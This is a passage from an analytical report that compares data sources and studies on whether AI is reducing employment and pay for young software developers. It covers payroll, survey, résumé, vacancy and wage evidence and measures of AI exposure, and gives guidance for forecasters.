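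Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed group fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use of Anthropic's Claude relative to the size of their workforce, and least in the states with the lowest use. AI could explain this pattern, but the states that use Claude heavily may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms that hired heavily during the pandemic.

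Most of the adjustment came through hiring. The researchers count a hire when a worker first appears at a firm and a separation when a worker disappears from one. Each rate is the twelve-month total divided by the number employed a year earlier. Hiring rates fell after 2022 at every age and level of exposure, but among young workers a gap opened between the most and least exposed occupations. Separation rates also fell, and for young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If employers had dismissed exposed juniors in large numbers, the separation rate for those juniors should have risen relative to that of other young workers.

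Total separations include both resignations and layoffs, so they can fall even while layoffs rise, because fewer people resign when jobs are scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees. The payroll data are strong evidence that hiring has slowed, but weaker evidence that layoffs of AI-exposed junior workers have stayed flat.

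Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect. Some of the divergence between occupations predates ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. Base pay has diverged much less than employment, and the employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

### Software developers aged 22 to 25

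The 19% shortfall covers other occupations as well as programming, because the two most exposed groups also contain customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and sales managers. When the researchers remove every computer occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers barely changes, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. The shortfall would therefore be much the same even if nothing had happened to junior programmers.

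The study's appendix charts software developers separately by age. According to the 2025 edition by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by September 2025, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. Among all workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, that edition reports a fall of only 6%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard, updated in October 2026, still shows large declines for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest.

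The 20% figure measures the fall from a peak, which always gives a larger fall than measuring from a month on either side. It also predates changes in how the researchers match and fill in occupations, so a forecaster shouldn't join it to newer figures as if they were one series. The dashboard's published history can change between releases, because it covers the latest five years and firms drop in and out as that window moves forward each month. Anyone using the dashboard to test a forecast should save a copy of each release.

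### The mismatch with the national survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their ADP payroll results against the ACS for 2022 to 2024. For 22- to 25-year-olds, they subtracted employment growth in the least exposed group from growth in the most exposed group. The difference was −13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only −2.2 in the ACS, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The ACS interval includes zero and excludes a gap as large as ADP's.

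Restricting the ACS to full-time employees, to resemble ADP's sample, hardly changes its estimate. The revised population weights account for some of the difference, since counting respondents without weights moves the ACS figure from −0.022 to −0.047. Most of the disagreement comes from particular industries:

| Industry | ACS gap | ADP gap |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −0.213 | −0.231 |
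| Goods-producing | +0.057 | −0.037 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −0.049 | −0.109 |
| Education, health and public administration | +0.245 | −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | −0.015 | −0.080 |

In professional services, information and finance, where many programmers work, employment of the most exposed young workers fell by similar amounts in the two sources, 8% in the ACS and 6% in the ADP data. These industries employ 34% of the young workers in ADP's sample but only 22% of those in the ACS, which partly explains why ADP's overall gap is larger.

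The mismatch is a strong reason not to apply the 19% shortfall to the whole country, but a weaker objection to the series for young developers. Even so, the ACS estimate for the three white-collar industries has a wide interval (−0.353 to −0.072) and covers accountants and bank tellers as well as programmers.

### Government administrative records

Employers have to report their workers' earnings to state governments for tax and unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau combines these reports into the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which give employment and hiring by age, industry and state. They cover nearly every employer, so they avoid both the selection of firms in ADP's data and the small samples of the CPS.

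Their main weakness for this purpose is that they do not record occupation. A programmer at a bank is counted in the same cell as the bank's tellers and loan officers, so a researcher can only compare industries that employ many people in exposed occupations with industries that employ few.

Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, made that comparison. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, early-career hiring fell immediately after the release of ChatGPT in the more exposed combinations of industry and state, but after adjustment some of these trends may have started earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the unadjusted pattern as support for their own finding because it covers nearly all employers and also shows a decline. This makes it less likely that the fall is specific to ADP's clients, but it cannot confirm the size of the fall among programmers. The speed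 of the response also makes it harder to attribute to AI doing the work, because few firms could have reorganised around a chatbot within months.

### Résumé data and the Danish comparison

Several companies compile the career histories that people publish on sites such as LinkedIn. These records show employers, job titles and dates, so researchers can count junior employees by grade and follow individual firms. ADP, by contrast, removes firms' names from the data it shares, which prevents the Stanford researchers from identifying which ones use AI.

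Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) used résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopt generative AI with firms that do not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, and firms increasingly removed exposed tasks from the junior jobs they advertised.

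This is closer to the forecaster's question than a comparison of occupations, because it links the fall to firms that use AI. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that has already decided to employ fewer juniors may buy AI tools as part of the same plan. It would then look like a firm that cut its juniors because of AI.

Evidence from Denmark points the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) find similar employment patterns by age, but the changes within Danish firms are unrelated to whether the employer encourages staff to use AI. If AI were replacing juniors, the fall should be larger where employers promote it. Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Danish workers may use AI without being encouraged to. A Danish firm that encourages AI use may only be offering a chatbot subscription, while an American adopter may be rebuilding its processes. Danish employers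 may also cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. Or something other than AI may be reducing young people's employment in both countries. The Danish result is a good reason to keep this last explanation open until researchers measure adoption the same way in both countries.

Profiles have their own biases. Programmers are more likely than warehouse workers to keep one, which helps here, but people update them late, and a new graduate without a job may not have one. The companies that compile profiles also have to infer seniority from job titles. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using profiles compiled by Revelio Labs, concluded that remote work explained the falling share of juniors among new hires better than AI did. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same regression on ADP records, AI exposure was the better predictor. Revelio classified workers by the seniority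 of their role, while Brynjolfsson's team classified them by age, so the disagreement may come from the definition of a junior as well as from the sample.

### Job advertisements

Vacancies are attractive as an early signal because employers can rewrite an advertisement long before a change in hiring alters their headcount. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) used Lightcast's collection of advertisements to study software developers specifically. It defined a junior vacancy as one asking for three years' experience or less, and a senior vacancy as one asking for four or more.

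In the twelve months after November 2022, junior developer vacancies fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. Junior vacancies in other computing and mathematical occupations fell by less, and mechanical engineering showed no such decline. The decline was concentrated in larger firms and larger labour markets. Employers also asked for more experience, mainly within the same job titles. In the junior vacancies that remained, they put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail.

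The rise in required experience makes the 15% decline harder to interpret. Suppose employers advertise 100 junior and 100 senior jobs, then change eight of the junior advertisements to ask for four years' experience instead of three. There are now 92 junior and 108 senior vacancies, so the ratio of junior to senior has fallen by 15%, from 1 to 0.85, although the total number of vacancies is the same. A new graduate is worse off, because eight jobs are now out of reach. But the work in those jobs may not have changed, so the decline is weak evidence that AI has taken it over.

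The ratio's timing is also a reason for caution, because it began to change almost immediately after the release of ChatGPT. Developers were then using ChatGPT mainly for examples and preliminary solutions that they had to check. Some employers may have acted on what they expected later tools to do, but the tools available in late 2022 could not plausibly have caused such a sudden break by doing junior developers' work.

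The content of advertised jobs also changes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, using a language model to identify the tasks in each and judge whether AI could speed them up. From the third quarter of 2023, the average exposure of advertised work to AI fell. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39% from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. Junior jobs changed in both ways. The number of vacancies for "junior developers" could therefore stay steady while the work they do changes greatly.

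Vacancies also don't always lead to hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. If writing an advertisement takes almost no effort with AI, the number of advertisements can rise without an increase in hiring.

### How postings can rise while young developers' employment falls

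US software job listings have partly recovered since early 2025. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites Indeed figures, reported by CNBC, showing that software development listings rose by almost 15% from late February 2025 to October 2026, while listings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, compared with about 37% below at the start of that period.

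Total software postings are a poor measure of junior hiring because they can recover without much benefit to people starting their careers. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, although many of these were also senior.

Junior employment could keep falling for a while even if junior hiring had also recovered. Suppose firms hire 100 developers a year at age 22 and keep each until age 26, so the four-year age band holds 400 people. Hiring then halves for three years before recovering to 75.

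| Year | Hired | Turned 26 | Employed at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 350 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| 4 | 75 | 100 | 225 |
| 5 | 75 | 50 | 250 |

Employment responds slowly to changes in hiring. It falls by only 12.5% in the year that hiring halves. In the fourth year hiring rises by half, but employment falls by another 10% because the 75 people who arrive are fewer than the 100 who were hired before the slump and are now leaving the age band. A forecaster who watched only employment would notice the recovery a year late.

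By the same arithmetic, a fall in employment is not enough to determine when hiring dropped or by how much. If hiring drops once by a share *h*, then after *t* years, up to four, employment in the band is down by *h* × *t*/4. A 20% fall over a little less than three years, roughly what the 2025 edition found for young developers, could follow from a 28% drop in hiring at the start or a 40% drop two years before the end. The timing matters for judging AI's role, because a drop in late 2022 came before coding agents, while one in late 2023 was closer to their arrival.

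The baseline matters for the same reason. Tech Times UK reports that young developers' employment fell by nearly 20% "from 2024" and attributes the figure to Stanford's AI Index. The 2024 baseline is probably a mistake, because the article's other figure, a 16% decline for young people in exposed fields, also matches the 2025 edition of the Stanford study, which measures from late 2022. In the example, a 20% fall within a single year would require hiring to drop by 80%.

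A general hiring slowdown can by itself create a gap between occupations in the employment of 22-to-25-year-olds. Most programmers start work at 22 or later, after a degree. In many less exposed jobs, people start at 18, so some are already employed when they turn 22. Suppose employers hire 100 programmers a year at 22, while in a less exposed job they hire 50 people at that age and another 50 turn 22 having joined earlier. If all employers halve their hiring, the age band loses 50 programmers in the first year but only 25 people in the other job, so programmers' employment falls twice as fast.

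Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. In both cases, hiring patterns differ less between the occupations. This is a fair reply for exposed occupations in general, but it doesn't show how much of the fall among young programmers comes from low hiring across the whole job market.

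### Which series to use

The ADP dashboard is the best source for the number of employed young developers, and its series for developers is more relevant than the 19% headline. The ratio of developers aged 22 to 25 to those aged 35 to 49 in the same release is a useful measure. A general slump in software or a bias toward growing firms affects both groups, so using the ratio removes much of the effect. The ratio can also fall because firms are hiring more developers aged 35 to 49, so a forecaster should also look at the count for each group.

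Hiring is a better early warning than employment. The Stanford study's hiring rates are the most trustworthy published measure, although they cover groups of occupations rather than developers alone. Data on junior vacancies are available sooner, but a forecaster should fix the definition of junior in advance, track both the number of junior vacancies and their ratio to senior ones, and check whether employers are asking for more experience. If a change in vacancies does not appear in hiring within about a year, it probably reflects how employers advertise jobs.

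The ACS and the government's administrative records are best for checking whether a fall in jobs at ADP's clients extends to other employers. Since the Census Bureau warns against comparing totals, the safer statistic from the ACS is the share of developers aged 22 to 25. The closest equivalent in the administrative records is early-career hiring in industries that employ many programmers. Both sources are published too late to start a forecast, but they can still be used to correct one. The CPS is useful for the whole economy, or for programmers of all ages over several years, but a monthly change in its count of young developers is no reason to change a forecast.

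Résumé data are the best choice when the employer's identity matters, for example when separating firms that use AI heavily from those that do not. They are also the only series here that can show who has joined a particular AI lab, since ADP's records are anonymous and a lab's vacancies do not include the names of the people it hired.

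## Reading programmers' pay

Junior employment can fall because firms want fewer juniors or because fewer people apply, and pay helps distinguish these causes. If firms want fewer juniors, they can fill their remaining posts at lower pay, so pay and employment both fall. If applicants become scarce, firms have to outbid one another, so pay rises while employment falls.

| What changes | Junior pay | Junior employment |
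|---|---|---|
| Firms want fewer juniors | Falls | Falls |
| Firms want fewer juniors, but salaries cannot fall | Stays the same | Falls further |
| Fewer people apply | Rises | Falls |
| More people apply | Falls | Rises |
| Firms want fewer juniors and more people apply | Falls | Could go either way |

Pay cannot show why firms want fewer juniors. Coding agents and higher interest rates both reduce demand for them, so both produce the first row. Rising pay doesn't rule out AI either, because in Autor and Thompson's theory, automating an occupation's simple tasks raises pay and reduces employment. Unemployment among would-be programmers helps distinguish the explanations, because it should be low if applicants are scarce and high if employers have lost interest in them.

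### What the payroll records show

ADP's records include each worker's annual base salary. After adjusting for inflation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends between age groups or between more and less exposed occupations. The employment gap among young workers is much larger, so employers seem to have changed hiring much more than pay.

An average over all employees can hide changes, so the researchers also looked separately at people who stayed at the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at every age. Starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure among young new hires, but it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs among older ones.

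Software developers were an exception. After the release of ChatGPT, pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers, though the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. The faster growth is more likely to reflect a change in the mix of young developers with jobs than a shortage of applicants. Falling employment in the younger group is consistent with a shortage, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that possibility, but other evidence suggests there isn't one. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, report an Associated Press estimate that about 7.1% of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering are unemployed, partly because so many students enrolled during the coding boom.

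### Why flat pay can hide weaker demand

Salaries adjust slowly. Employers avoid cutting them because cuts anger the staff they want to keep, and offering new graduates less than last year's intake received can cause similar trouble. Freezing salaries while prices rise is easier. With inflation at 3% a year, a starting salary frozen at $80,000 for three years loses about 8.5% of its purchasing power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give slow adjustment as one possible reason they found so little change in pay.

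When pay can't fall, employment falls further. Suppose AI reduces the number of juniors that firms want at current salaries by 10%. Suppose also that each 1% cut in pay raises the number of juniors firms want by 1% and lowers the number of people willing to take the job by 1%. If pay can adjust, pay and employment each fall by about 5%. If it can't, employment falls by the full 10%. A forecaster should therefore expect flat pay and falling employment in the first years of a fall in demand.

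A change in who is employed can also raise average pay. Suppose a firm has 100 junior programmers, of whom 60 maintain websites for $80,000 a year and 40 work on its servers for $110,000. Their average pay is $92,000. The firm then stops replacing the website programmers who leave, until only 20 remain:

(20 × $80,000 + 40 × $110,000) / 60 = $100,000.

Average junior pay has risen by 8.7%, although nobody got a raise and the firm employs 40% fewer juniors. If the firm had also cut every salary by 5%, the average would still have risen, to $95,000.

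This effect may explain some of the rise in pay across the computer industry. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis reports that employment in computer systems design has fallen by 5% since late 2022, while average weekly wages have risen by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. Losing 5% of workers, all earning half the average, would by itself have raised average pay by only about 2.6%. That is well short of the 9-point difference from the national figure, so either the mix of workers changed much more than the net loss of jobs suggests, or many remaining workers received real raises.

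The ADP figures also cover only base salary. They leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and equity (shares in the employer), which tend to be largest in well-paid, AI-exposed occupations. If a technology firm pays a junior $120,000 in salary and $60,000 a year in shares, then halves the shares for the next intake, total pay falls by 17% but base pay doesn't change. Equity can be very large at AI labs. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have cashed out $14 billion.

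### Studies that find lower wages

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that exposure to AI lowers pay. It covers industries that rely on office and knowledge work, including information, finance and professional services. It compares more and less exposed occupations within the same industry, using the US government's annual wage survey, and within the same firm, using Revelio's data on careers and job advertisements.

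They report how far pay fell in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 10th:

| Measure of pay | Relative fall since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, government survey, 2025 | 4.9% |
| Advertised wages, 2026 | 8.7% |
| Starting pay, all new positions, 2026 | 10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions, 2026 | 7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions, 2026 | 3.2% |
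| Starting pay, senior positions, 2026 | 1.8%, not statistically significant |

The fall in starting pay was largest in the information industry, which includes software publishers. It also appeared among junior staff of all ages, including those over 40. But the 10.8% fall for all new positions is larger than the fall at any single grade, so lower pay within grades can't explain all of it. Part must come from a different mix of grades or from how the estimates weight firms. The 7.5% fall for junior positions is the better figure for a forecaster.

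These results conflict with the Stanford study's on new hires' pay. Azar and colleagues found larger falls in starting pay than in the pay reported in the government survey, which could be because new hires' pay should respond to the market sooner than everyone else's. But in the Stanford study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at new hires and found no clear effect on pay among the young.

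Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured pay. ADP records what employers pay, whereas Revelio estimates starting pay from advertisements, visa applications, salary websites and a government survey. Azar and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that advertised wages, which need no estimation, also fell. The teams also made different comparisons. Azar and colleagues define juniors by grade rather than age, and compare occupations within firms in a narrower set of industries. Their result is also relative, so if real pay for cleaners rose by 5% and real pay for programmers stayed the same, the method would show a fall of nearly 5% for programmers.

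The size of the estimates also depends on statistical choices. When Azar and colleagues removed the weights that make high- and low-exposure occupations more comparable, the effect in the government survey shrank to about a quarter of its original size. Giving every group of workers in the Revelio data equal weight cut the effect on starting pay by more than half. The estimates remained negative in all these checks, so some relative fall in pay for exposed office work seems likely, but its size is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

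Azar and colleagues also found that direct moves to other employers fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of their earlier rate, among workers in exposed occupations. Workers with fewer outside offers have less power to ask for raises, which fits the slower pay growth that the Stanford team found among people who stayed at their firms.

Freelance pay adjusts faster than salaries because clients and workers agree a new price for each job. Wang and colleagues summarise several studies that generally found lower demand or earnings for easily automated freelance work such as writing and translation. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites an estimate that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost 2% of their orders and 5% of their pay after the release of ChatGPT. Freelance programming rates may therefore respond before salaries do, although freelancers often do smaller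 and more self-contained jobs than employees.

In Denmark, chatbot use has not measurably changed workers' pay, even though most of the workers studied negotiate it every year. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations, including software development, to official earnings records. By December 2024, chatbot users earned about the same as similar non-users, and the study rules out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that the result also holds for early-career jobs.

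The Danish study is good evidence that using a chatbot did not by itself change a worker's pay. It is weaker evidence about demand for an occupation. If AI makes all programming work cheaper, pay could fall equally for programmers who use it and those who don't, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the drop. The data also end before coding agents became common.

Opposing effects within the same data may also cancel out. Across 205 American occupations, Davis found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022. But the relationship varied with the experience premium, the extra pay that experienced workers earn over beginners. A standard increase in exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no premium and 0.2 points higher in those with some of the highest premiums. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners'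 knowledge and making experience more valuable, but the effects are small.

### Starting salaries for computer science graduates

American employers expected to pay 2026 computer science graduates an average of $81,535, up 6.9% from the year before, according to *Salaries Expected to Climb for Class of 2026 Grads Despite Flat Hiring* (National Association of Colleges and Employers, 2026). Computer science had the largest projected increase of any group of bachelor's degrees, although employers expected to hire about the same number of graduates overall.

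This is weak evidence of strong demand for junior programmers. Only 150 employers responded, about a fifth of those asked, and the base salaries they gave in late 2025 were projections. NACE's *Average starting salary for Class of 2024 shows mild gain* used data that colleges submitted up to May 2025, so on the same schedule, actual salaries for the class of 2026 will not appear until mid-2027.

Average starting salaries can rise even when graduates are struggling to find work, because the average covers only those who get a job. If firms that used to hire 100 graduates now hire only the 60 strongest, the average may rise while the other 40 look for work. Hollingsworth and Forster also report that graduates increasingly find jobs at smaller businesses rather than technology giants, and a survey of employers that recruit through colleges may miss many of these smaller businesses. A forecaster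 should therefore read starting salaries together with the share of graduates who have jobs.

Earnings several years after graduation are even less useful as an early signal. EdSource's *These college majors lead to the highest-paying jobs for California students* (2026) found that computer science was among the best-paid degrees four years after graduation. Those graduates had finished college by 2022, before ChatGPT was available.

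### Pay at AI labs

AI labs pay their staff far more than ordinary employers pay junior programmers. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employees in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year, about sixteen times the projected starting salary of a computer science graduate, though the average includes senior staff and people who do no research.

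The gap has been widening. OpenAI's 110 British employees received an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, up from £1.1 million a year earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese report of a Guardian article. Together they received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in equity, and AI researchers received the most. Because two-thirds of the total was equity, these figures depend heavily on investors' enthusiasm for OpenAI.

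Scarce talent is enough to explain such pay. A researcher who makes training 1% more efficient at a lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing saves it $100 million, so the researcher's value grows with the lab's computing budget even if AI automates nothing. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that employers pay partly to stop a rival from getting the same person, and that how long they can keep paying depends on their cash flow. It cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, which looks like companies bidding for a limited group of people.

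The shortage also seems narrow. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports that employers in NACE's survey expected to pay new computer science PhDs less than the year before. A doctorate in the subject is evidently not enough to earn what AI labs pay their researchers. But the same employers also expected to pay engineering PhDs 7.2% less, so the drop for computer science may have little to do with AI.

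Automation could also widen the gap. If agents do more of the coding, a researcher with good ideas can test more of them and becomes more valuable, while a junior programmer becomes less valuable. But pay at the top would be about as likely to rise from scarce talent alone, and the available figures show little sign that pay at the bottom is falling. Graduates' projected salaries rose, and young developers' base pay kept up with that of their older colleagues. The widening gap so far is mainly evidence of competition for researchers, so it should barely change a forecaster's estimate of automated AI research.

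Comparing pay within the labs would be more informative. If a lab's total pay, including equity, stagnated for newly hired junior engineers but kept rising for researchers, a general boom in AI spending would be a less convincing explanation for the gap, because both groups are paid from the same budget. The lab might still just be short of researchers, so a forecaster would also need to know whether it was hiring fewer junior engineers and giving their work to agents.

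## Scoring which tasks AI can do

Economists usually calculate an occupation's exposure to AI by splitting its work into tasks, rating each task and averaging the ratings.

### The Eloundou score

Most scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of about 1,000 occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) considered whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse.

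- A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this (direct exposure).
- It scores 0.5 if this would also require extra software built around the model.
- Otherwise it scores 0.

An early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks, while people rated broader work activities and some of the tasks. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores. Tasks that O\*NET calls core count twice as much as supplementary ones.

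Suppose an occupation has four core tasks that score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and two supplementary tasks that score 1 and 0. Its exposure is

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.5.

Tasks that need extra software get half weight because that software requires investment, and the choice of weight greatly affects the scores. By the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 if these tasks count for nothing, 0.30 if they count half and 0.46 if they count fully. Programmers now have much of this software, in the form of agents that read a company's code, change it and test the result, so a half weight is probably too low for their tasks.

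Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Their human raters knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and human and GPT-4 ratings agreed only about two-thirds of the time. Most importantly for a forecaster, the score does not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. The scores are still an early hint of how the layers of AI research might differ, because occupations that rely on programming skills tended to score high and those that rely on science and critical thinking low.

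O\*NET has one task list per occupation, so a beginner and a veteran in the same occupation get the same score even though their work can differ a lot. When Anthropic surveyed users of its Claude models in spring 2026, the share of their tasks that respondents said AI could do alone was about 10 percentage points lower among people with at least 15 years of experience than among people in their first year of work. The respondents were regular Claude users, so the gap may be larger or smaller among other workers.

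Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the GPT-4 ratings to form the five exposure groups in their payroll study. When they repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13% each time. The pattern is therefore unlikely to result from one rating method. But most such scores rate desk work as more exposed than physical work, so anything else that has hurt young desk workers since 2022 could produce the same pattern.

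### Measuring actual use

The Eloundou score estimates what people could do with AI. Since 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, which measures what people use Claude for. A classifier matches sampled conversations to O\*NET tasks, then labels how the person used the model.

In automation, the person hands Claude the task with little further input, giving either a single instruction or an instruction followed by corrections. In augmentation, which the Stanford researchers call complementary use, the person learns from Claude, works through the task with it or asks it for comments. For example, a programmer who tells Claude to write a function and accepts the result is using it for automation, while one who asks why a function fails is using it for augmentation.

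The balance between automation and complementary use depends heavily on the product. According to beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, Anthropic analysed 500,000 coding interactions in 2025 and classed 79% of conversations in Claude Code, its coding agent, as automation, compared with 49% in its ordinary chat application. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that complementary use had grown to just over half of chat conversations, while automation still dominated among programs that call Claude directly. People who wanted to delegate work might have moved from chat to agents, so a forecaster who looked only at chat might mistake that move for a decline in automation.

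People also delegate more of the same task when they use an agent. In Anthropic's data from spring 2026, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. About two-thirds of the difference in autonomy between chat and Claude Code came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks.

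Even a correct label for a conversation is little evidence of who would otherwise have done the work. A senior engineer who delegates a small script to Claude might otherwise have given it to a junior, written it themselves or left it unwritten. All three cases count as automation, but only the first takes work away from a junior.

### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined the two approaches in a measure they call observed exposure. They calculate it in four steps:

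1. Keep the tasks to which Eloundou and colleagues gave 0.5 or 1.
2. Count a task as covered if people use Claude for it often enough at work.
3. Give full weight to fully automated use and half weight to complementary use.
4. Average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Computer and mathematical occupations as a whole have an observed exposure of 33%, compared with 94% on the Eloundou measure of what is feasible.

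An occupation would score about 33% if people automated tasks that fill a third of their time, or if they used Claude only as an assistant on tasks that fill two-thirds of it, so the score is not the share of work that AI does. A task counts as covered once enough people anywhere use Claude for it, though many employers may not use it for that task at all. But the measure leaves out models from other companies, which lowers the score.

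The 75% figure also applies to fewer people than it seems to. US statistics separate computer programmers, who mostly write code to someone else's design, from software developers, who also design the software. In 2019 there were about 430,000 programmers and 1.8 million software developers. Many graduates whom this report calls junior programmers count as software developers in these statistics, and developers have a lower observed exposure.

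Massenkoff and McCrory tested their measure against the official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, whereas the Eloundou score alone had no such relationship. This is modest support for their measure, since the official forecasters may have relied on similar views about AI. Massenkoff and McCrory also used the CPS to track young people starting jobs. Since the release of ChatGPT, workers aged 22 to 25 have entered the most exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022. The result is barely statistically significant, but it adds to the evidence from payroll records that employers are hiring fewer young people, and it comes from a different source.

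### Automation and complementary use compared

If AI is doing beginners' work, young people's employment should fall most where people use it for automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by estimating an equation for each age group:

change in employment = *a* + *b*₁ × automation + *b*₂ × complementary use + *b*₃ × overall use + error.

Each observation is an occupation, and larger occupations get more weight. The regression relates the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 to automation, complementary use and overall use, which come from the Anthropic Economic Index and are measured in standard deviations. Occupations that score high on one of these measures tend to score high on the others, so the researchers included all three in the same regression. The coefficient *b*₁ is therefore the difference in employment change associated with one standard deviation more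 automation, among occupations with the same complementary and overall use.

| Age | Automation | Complementary use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −0.098\* | 0.016 | −0.029 |
| 26–30 | −0.036\* | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 31–34 | −0.017 | 0.014 | −0.017 |
| 35–40 | −0.014 | 0.004 | −0.023 |
| 41–49 | −0.008 | 0.024\* | −0.020 |
| 50 and over | −0.006 | 0.015 | −0.037\* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

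For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 13 points. Neither of the other two measures was significantly associated with their employment. The automation coefficient shrank steadily with age. These figures use Claude data released in March 2025. With later releases, which also cover programs that call Claude directly, the coefficient for the youngest group is −0.084.

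This is the best evidence in the Stanford study that AI is replacing young workers. If employers had stopped hiring in every occupation where people use chatbots, overall use should have had a clear negative coefficient as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that explanations based on interest rates, education or remote work do not predict a decline concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, or one that is smaller for older workers.

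The age pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that slowed hiring in certain occupations would hurt the youngest workers most, whether or not AI was involved. The difference between automation and complementary use is harder to explain by a general slowdown in hiring, although work that is easy to hand to AI may also be easy to postpone or send abroad.

The first Claude data appeared more than two years after employment began to diverge, so causation could run the other way, with short-staffed teams delegating more to AI. The regression also compares occupations, so it cannot show whether the employers that automated were the ones that hired fewer young people. Many occupations had too few Claude conversations to classify and received a score of zero, but the patterns are similar when occupations with little use are dropped.

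The researchers fitted the regression to more than 600 occupations, most of which have nothing to do with software, so −0.098 is not an estimate for programmers. If software developers were two standard deviations above average on automation, the regression would predict employment growth about 20 points lower for the youngest of them, but that prediction would come mostly from data on other occupations.

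### Why a fixed score misses progress

Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks with the models available in early 2023 in mind. A programming task scores 1 if one of those models could halve the time it took. It still scores 1 in 2026, when an agent might do the whole task without help. Computer and mathematical occupations were already so close to the maximum that their score could hardly rise, however much AI improved.

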